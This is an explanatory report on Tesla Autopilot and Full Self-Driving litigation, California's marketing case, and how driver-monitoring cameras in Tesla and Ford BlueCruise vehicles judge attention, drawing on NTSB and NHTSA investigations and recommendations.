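The two California trials involved different facts and claims. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot. Tesla pointed out that she had used Autopilot on city streets, against the manual's advice.

The second trial, in October 2023, was the first over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, killing him and injuring his two passengers. Lee had been drinking, and Tesla disputed whether Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect.

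A car has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its intended design. In *Benavides*, Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim before the trial, and the jury instead considered whether the design itself was unsafe. The Lee and *Benavides* verdicts do not contradict each other, because a car can match its design exactly and that design can still let drivers stop watching the road.

The victims' positions also differed. Hsu sued over her own injuries after using Autopilot against Tesla's instructions. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing outside a parked car and had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. Tesla could reduce its share of the fault by blaming McGee, but that gave the jury no reason to blame the people he hit.

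The family of Walter Huang, the Mountain View driver, settled with Tesla for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, just before trial. The jury would have heard about both his phone game and Autosteer's turn out of the lane. Because the case settled, no jury decided how to divide the fault between them.

### What a verdict establishes about a design

In *Benavides*, one jury found Tesla partly liable for one crash, based on the evidence it heard. The verdict does not require Tesla to change its cars, and a jury in another case could reach a different conclusion. The 33 percent is the jury's judgment of Tesla's fault relative to McGee's, not a measure of how much Autopilot contributes to crashes in general.

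The verdict also does not show what was wrong with the car. The jury considered all three design theories and the claim about warnings, and Tesla says nothing in the record shows which it accepted. An engineer could not tell from the verdict whether to add a camera, restrict the roads where Autopilot can be used or lengthen the lockout.

A verdict for Tesla also would not prove that the design is sound. The plaintiff has to prove the case, so Tesla can win even with a poor design if the evidence is weak or the defect did not cause that crash.

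### California's case over the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". NHTSA later criticised the name "Autopilot" too, but California could suspend Tesla's licences over the company's advertising.

In December 2025, the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing had broken state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to change its wording. Tesla objected that no customer had come forward to complain. It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and it now stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026, the department said it would not suspend the licences.

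The department did not have to show that the names caused a crash. In *Benavides*, Tesla said McGee knew his car was not fully self-driving and would not stop for a stop sign. It also said he had never heard the statements by Elon Musk that the plaintiffs quoted to the jury. If Tesla was right, clearer marketing would probably not have made him watch the road.

Tesla has made a similar argument against buyers suing over its self-driving promises. It told a federal appeals court that there is no proof they all saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

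## Camera monitoring and hands-free driving, 2021–2026

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued that Tesla should have used a camera to check whether drivers were watching the road. By the time of the trial, Tesla had been using one for four years, and Ford and General Motors relied on cameras to let drivers take their hands off the wheel. But in two fatal crashes in 2024, Ford's system registered no distraction in the five seconds before the drivers hit stationary cars.

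### How a camera judges attention

A monitoring camera films the driver's face, and software estimates the position of the head and the direction of the eyes. Some systems also track the eyelids, because eyes closed for longer than a blink suggest the driver is falling asleep. The software needs rules for how long a driver may look away and what counts as looking back.

The rules in Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways, are unusually well documented because of the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the camera sat on top of the steering column and the monitoring worked like this:

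1. The software assigned the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument panel, the central touchscreen or the footwell. Only the windshield counted as attentive.
2. After five seconds of looking elsewhere without a break, the driver got an alert. It was a silent message if he was looking at the instrument panel, and a message with a chime if he was looking anywhere else.
3. A driver who missed the silent message got the chime three seconds later.
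4. If he still did not look up, the car added a continuous sound and a vibration.
5. Finally, it braked to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it could not see the lane lines.

Even a 0.2-second look at the windshield restarted the five-second timer. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96 percent of the trip looking elsewhere without ever getting an alert.

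Unlike a torque sensor, a camera can detect that a driver holding the wheel is reading a phone in his lap. But a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, so his gaze does not prove that he is paying attention.

Driver-monitoring cameras do not necessarily check for drowsiness, even while the car is steering and the driver has least to do. Ford designed the BlueCruise monitor to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. Ford's separate drowsiness feature relied on variations in the driver's steering, so it could not operate while BlueCruise was steering. Teslarati reported that Tesla's UK manual described a camera-based drowsiness warning that was active only when Autopilot was off.

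A single image is also poor evidence of whether a driver is awake. The only image of the driver in one of the Ford crashes, taken two seconds before impact, seems to show one eye closed and the other partly open. The gaze data show that he was awake and glancing between the touchscreen and the road, so the camera may have caught a blink.

### Tesla's cabin camera

Tesla began using its cabin camera to monitor drivers in May 2021, according to release notes cited in Hypebeast's *Tesla Is Using In-Car Cameras To Make Sure Drivers Pay Attention*. Owners had reason to welcome the change. Cristovao pointed out in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y* that the torque sensor sometimes prompted people who were already holding the wheel.

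The camera sits above the rear-view mirror, where it can see the driver's hands and arms as well as the face. In 2025, however, Tesla told owners in *Cabin Camera*, from an edition of the Model X manual for China, that the camera was inactive in cars without Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

Tesla lists several conditions in which the camera may fail to produce a warning in Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning*, a manual page about a related feature:

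- **Obstruction.** The lens may be dirty, damaged or covered. The same applies to the infrared lamps that light the driver's face.
- **Lighting.** Sunrise, sunset, tunnels and flickering light can all interfere with the picture. In darkness the camera depends on the infrared lamps.
- **The driver's appearance.** Glasses, sunglasses, scarves, hats and caps can hide the features that the software looks for.

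The list concerns a warning for drivers who are not using Full Self-Driving, but the optical problems are probably similar when the system is on, since the car uses the same camera. When the picture is poor, the car can prompt the driver to hold the wheel, make the system unavailable, or keep driving as if the driver were attentive. In Consumer Reports' tests, Autopilot kept running with the camera covered.

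Sunglasses initially triggered attention warnings in Full Self-Driving even if the driver was watching the road. Tesla added support for them in version 12.5.4, in September 2024, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD attention monitoring system also checks for handheld devices*. The company now tells owners that the monitoring does not need a full view of the eyes. This spares attentive drivers needless warnings, but if the lenses hide the eyes completely, the software has to rely on head position, and a driver can look down at a phone or close their eyes without moving their head much.

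### Fewer prompts to hold the wheel

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer through junctions and city streets, yet it requires less contact with the wheel than Autopilot did in the crashes the NTSB investigated. The rules below come from the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of Tesla's Model 3 manual for Mexico, as of August 2026, and may differ in other markets.

The car periodically prompts the driver to apply slight force to the wheel unless the camera has a clear view of his hands and arms. If he repeatedly looks away, he gets a warning, which disappears once he starts paying attention again. If he keeps ignoring warnings, the system switches off for the rest of the drive. If he then fails to take the wheel, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and pulls over. Pulling over is an improvement on the Autopilot of 2016, which would stop in its lane.

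The manual gives no times for these steps, so owners cannot tell how long they may look away or how quickly they must look back.

Tesla has also relaxed the penalty. Five strikeouts still bring a one-week suspension, but the car now removes a strikeout after three and a half days without another, down from seven days in 2024. George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, had a strikeout about every four days. If they had been evenly spaced, he would never have been suspended under the 2026 rule.

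On the same manual page, Tesla marks Autosteer "if equipped" but not Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, so some cars seem to have cruise control without Autosteer. The wording does not show whether Tesla had stopped selling Autopilot by then, or in which countries.

### Texting at the wheel

Tesla tells drivers not to use handheld devices with any of its self-driving features. If the camera detects one, a message reminds the driver to pay attention.

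At the company's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Elon Musk called Tesla's driver monitoring "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road". He said that Tesla would look at the safety statistics and let people "text and drive essentially" within a month or two. When asked on X on 4 December whether drivers could text with version 14.2.1, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, reports both statements and notes that texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state.

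Musk argued that drivers who can't text with Full Self-Driving on will switch it off, text, and switch it on again, which is less safe than texting with it on (Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14* gives his remarks). This is plausible for drivers who are going to text anyway, because strict monitoring can push them to do it while driving manually.

Permission would also encourage people to text more, which weakens the argument for it. If a minute of texting with the system on carries half the risk of a minute with it off, the benefit disappears once permission doubles the time people spend texting. Tesla has published no figures on either the relative risk or the increase in texting.

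Alexandra Mueller of IIHS, who led the month-long Model 3 study, raised a more basic objection in comments to Rogelberg. Safety assessments of a Level 2 system assume that the driver is supervising it, so they no longer apply if the company tells drivers they may do something else. Tesla's own crash statistics have the same problem, because they come from drivers whom the car was prompting to watch the road. They cannot show how safe the system would be with drivers who were reading messages.

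Tesla had not yet sold customers a car that could drive unsupervised, which would remove the need to keep drivers engaged. In April 2026, asked when private owners would get unsupervised driving, Musk said he was "just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter", according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas — again* (2026). He had earlier predicted full autonomy by 2018 and unsupervised driving by June 2025.

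### Late warnings in poor visibility

Even with careful monitoring, drivers need to know when the car can no longer detect the road reliably. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. It added software, called a degradation detection system, that is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera image and warn the driver.

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether this works. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. In nine crashes, one of them fatal, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency wrote that the data "raise concerns" but did not find a defect. The new phase covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, the figure given in NHTSA's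 opening notice (2026).

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. Glare is more treacherous than thick fog, in which drivers can at least tell that visibility is bad. A driver who has lowered the sun visor may see the road well while glare dazzles the camera, and so have no visible sign that the car has stopped detecting the vehicle in front.

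Attention monitoring would not fix this, because a driver watching the road may still lose a second or two waiting for the car to slow down.

Tesla has developed a software update. It began work on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. AP (2026) reported that those three would not have occurred with the new software, a stronger claim than the one in NHTSA's document. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long before each crash the last alert came. The answers would show whether the drivers were warned in time to react.

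### The Katy crash and the sleeping drivers

On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 crossed a lawn in Katy, Texas, at high speed and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using Tesla's automated driving technology. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation three days later. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that it was unclear what part the technology had played, if any.

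The driver's statement to the police is an allegation. A driver who has killed someone has a reason to blame the car, and he may also be mistaken about whether the system was on, but he may be right. The car's logs should show whether it was steering itself and whether he was pressing a pedal, as the logs did in McGee's case.

In September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy about an NBC News report that had identified 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, of people who appeared to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how Tesla's safeguards perform when something blocks the camera or drivers use sunglasses or hats to interfere with it. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that Tesla and the two agencies did not immediately respond.

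The videos suggest that some drivers sleep at the wheel, but they are weak evidence of how many. People film what is unusual, some clips may be staged, and a short clip cannot show whether the car woke the driver soon afterwards. Krishnamoorthi's questions are more useful than his evidence because NHTSA could answer them on a test track. It could time how long the car takes to respond to a driver who sits upright with his eyes closed, with and without dark glasses.

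### BlueCruise: a camera and a map

The two Ford crashes are the best available test of whether cameras can keep drivers engaged. In 2017 the NTSB recommended two safeguards to six other manufacturers, and Ford's hands-free BlueCruise had both. It worked only on mapped, limited-access highways, and it tracked the driver's eyes.

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was traveling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and neither the car nor its driver braked. The Honda's driver died. The NTSB reconstructed where the Ford driver was looking in the five seconds before the crash.

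| Time before impact | Direction of gaze |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Touchscreen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Touchscreen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Touchscreen |
| 0.2 to 0 s | Road |

The driver was following directions to a charging station. He looked at the road three times, for one second in total, and each look reset the timer. The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

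The Ford driver had also received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the Ford was still about 880 feet from the Honda and needed about 430 feet to stop, under the braking assumptions used for the Tesla crashes. So the camera detected a real lapse and warned him while he still had room to stop, but within about three seconds he was looking at the touchscreen again. He may not have been able to see the danger when he looked up, because it was dark and a Chevrolet ahead of him in the same lane swerved around the Honda only at the last moment.

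The driver was traveling at 74.7 mph. Above 65 mph, Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles, because false detections at long range could make it brake for signs and bridges. That choice is defensible, but the owner's manual did not mention it, so even a driver who had read every page would not have known that watching for stopped cars at that speed was almost entirely up to him. Automatic emergency braking was on, but it did not detect a hazard. The NTSB noted that a new federal braking standard covers situations like these, which would eventually give drivers a backup that does not depend on their attention.

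### The phone on top of the wheel

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. Its driver was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. She was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened her impairment. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and in March 2026 the case still had no trial date, Newsday reported.

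According to the camera data, she looked at the windshield throughout the last five seconds. But the one saved image shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone.

Investigators tested this with a similar car and a volunteer in the same position. The volunteer held a phone on top of the wheel, upright and then sideways, and looked at it. Each time, the system recorded that he was looking through the windshield. The camera, mounted on the steering column and facing the driver, could not see anything between the wheel and the windshield. When he looked at a point just below the windshield, the system correctly classed his gaze as off the road. The eye-tracking was accurate, and the error came from the assumption that a driver who looks towards the road can see it.

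A camera above the mirror, like Tesla's, is more likely to capture a handheld phone, but it may have a worse view of the driver's eyes under the brim of a cap.

This crash is weaker evidence about monitoring than the San Antonio crash because the NTSB listed the driver's speed and impairment among the causes. A sober driver would have needed about 195 feet to stop at 45 mph, compared with about 410 feet at 72 mph. But Ford's system let her drive hands-free at 72 mph through roadworks. Its speed-limiting feature was optional and would have allowed 65 mph even if she had switched it on.

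The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both drivers' distraction, as it had in the four Tesla crashes. It said that Ford's combination of a camera and a torque sensor was an improvement on torque alone, and that restricting the system to mapped highways was beneficial. It concluded that a timer that restarts at a brief glance "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction".

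The agency does not think monitoring alone can keep drivers engaged. It suggested designs that keep the driver involved, such as steering shared between driver and car. These designs tend to follow the lane less precisely, which discourages drivers from relying entirely on the system. They help only in systems that require hands on the wheel, not in hands-free ones.

### What regulators and testers require

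Other organisations had already written stricter rules than Ford's. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, makes them a condition of its top ratings. The table compares them with the 2022 version of BlueCruise and with what Tesla discloses in its manual about Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

| | BlueCruise, 2022 | Euro NCAP | Full Self-Driving (Supervised), 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s | Time not stated |
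| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 s in total within 30 s | Warning if the driver "repeatedly looks away"; no times stated |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s | Not stated |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected | Message if the camera detects a handheld device |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Even at the lower figure, he had already passed the 10-second limit about five seconds before impact, unless he had reset the count by looking at the road for two full seconds. An alert at that point would have come about 550 feet from the Honda, leaving him enough room to stop if he reacted within about two and a half seconds.

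Euro NCAP's rules also leave gaps. If every two-second look at the road resets the count, a driver who repeatedly looks away for 2.9 seconds and back for 2 could have his eyes off the road 59 percent of the time without an alert. That is still much better than 96 percent, and two seconds is long enough to notice a stopped car.

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026, whether or not the automation is on. Drivers can turn the warning off. According to Tesla, the warning in its cars then stays off until the end of the drive, and when enabled it operates only while Full Self-Driving is not in control. The camera checks during Full Self-Driving are separate, and the driver cannot disable them.

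IIHS published a test for Level 2 safeguards in March 2024. Testers check how accurately a car tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and whether it registers a weight hung on the steering wheel as a hand. Consumer Reports also rates these systems, and the two organisations have disagreed about some of the same cars.

The United States has no rule on driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. In 2020, the NTSB asked SAE International to develop performance standards with NHTSA, but SAE never replied. NHTSA told the NTSB in July 2025 that it could write standards without SAE. It presented early research results that November but had not proposed a rule.

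The NTSB therefore replaced its old requests with new ones when it published the BlueCruise report on 31 March 2026.

| Number | Addressed to | Action requested |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | US Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds and designs that keep drivers engaged |
| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes |
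| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require them to record alerts, faults and whether the automation was available or on |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require monitoring that counts repeated short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and gives timely alerts |
| H-26-5 and H-26-6 | Ford | Improve its monitoring in the same ways; keep emergency braking on and limit speeding during BlueCruise |

H-26-4 goes further than H-17-42, the 2017 recommendation on monitoring. Neither a torque sensor nor the camera system in the 2022 Mach-E could meet H-26-4. It still doesn't specify a number of seconds, so NHTSA would have to choose one.

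The two recommendations on data address the uneven crash reporting that makes manufacturers hard to compare. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum that Ford staff read.

The NTSB closed its 2020 request to SAE as unanswered. It closed its two requests to NHTSA on driver monitoring as acceptable because of the agency's research, though NHTSA's list still showed them as open in June. Of the manufacturers' responses to recommendation H-17-42, it rated only Tesla's unacceptable, as it had in 2020.
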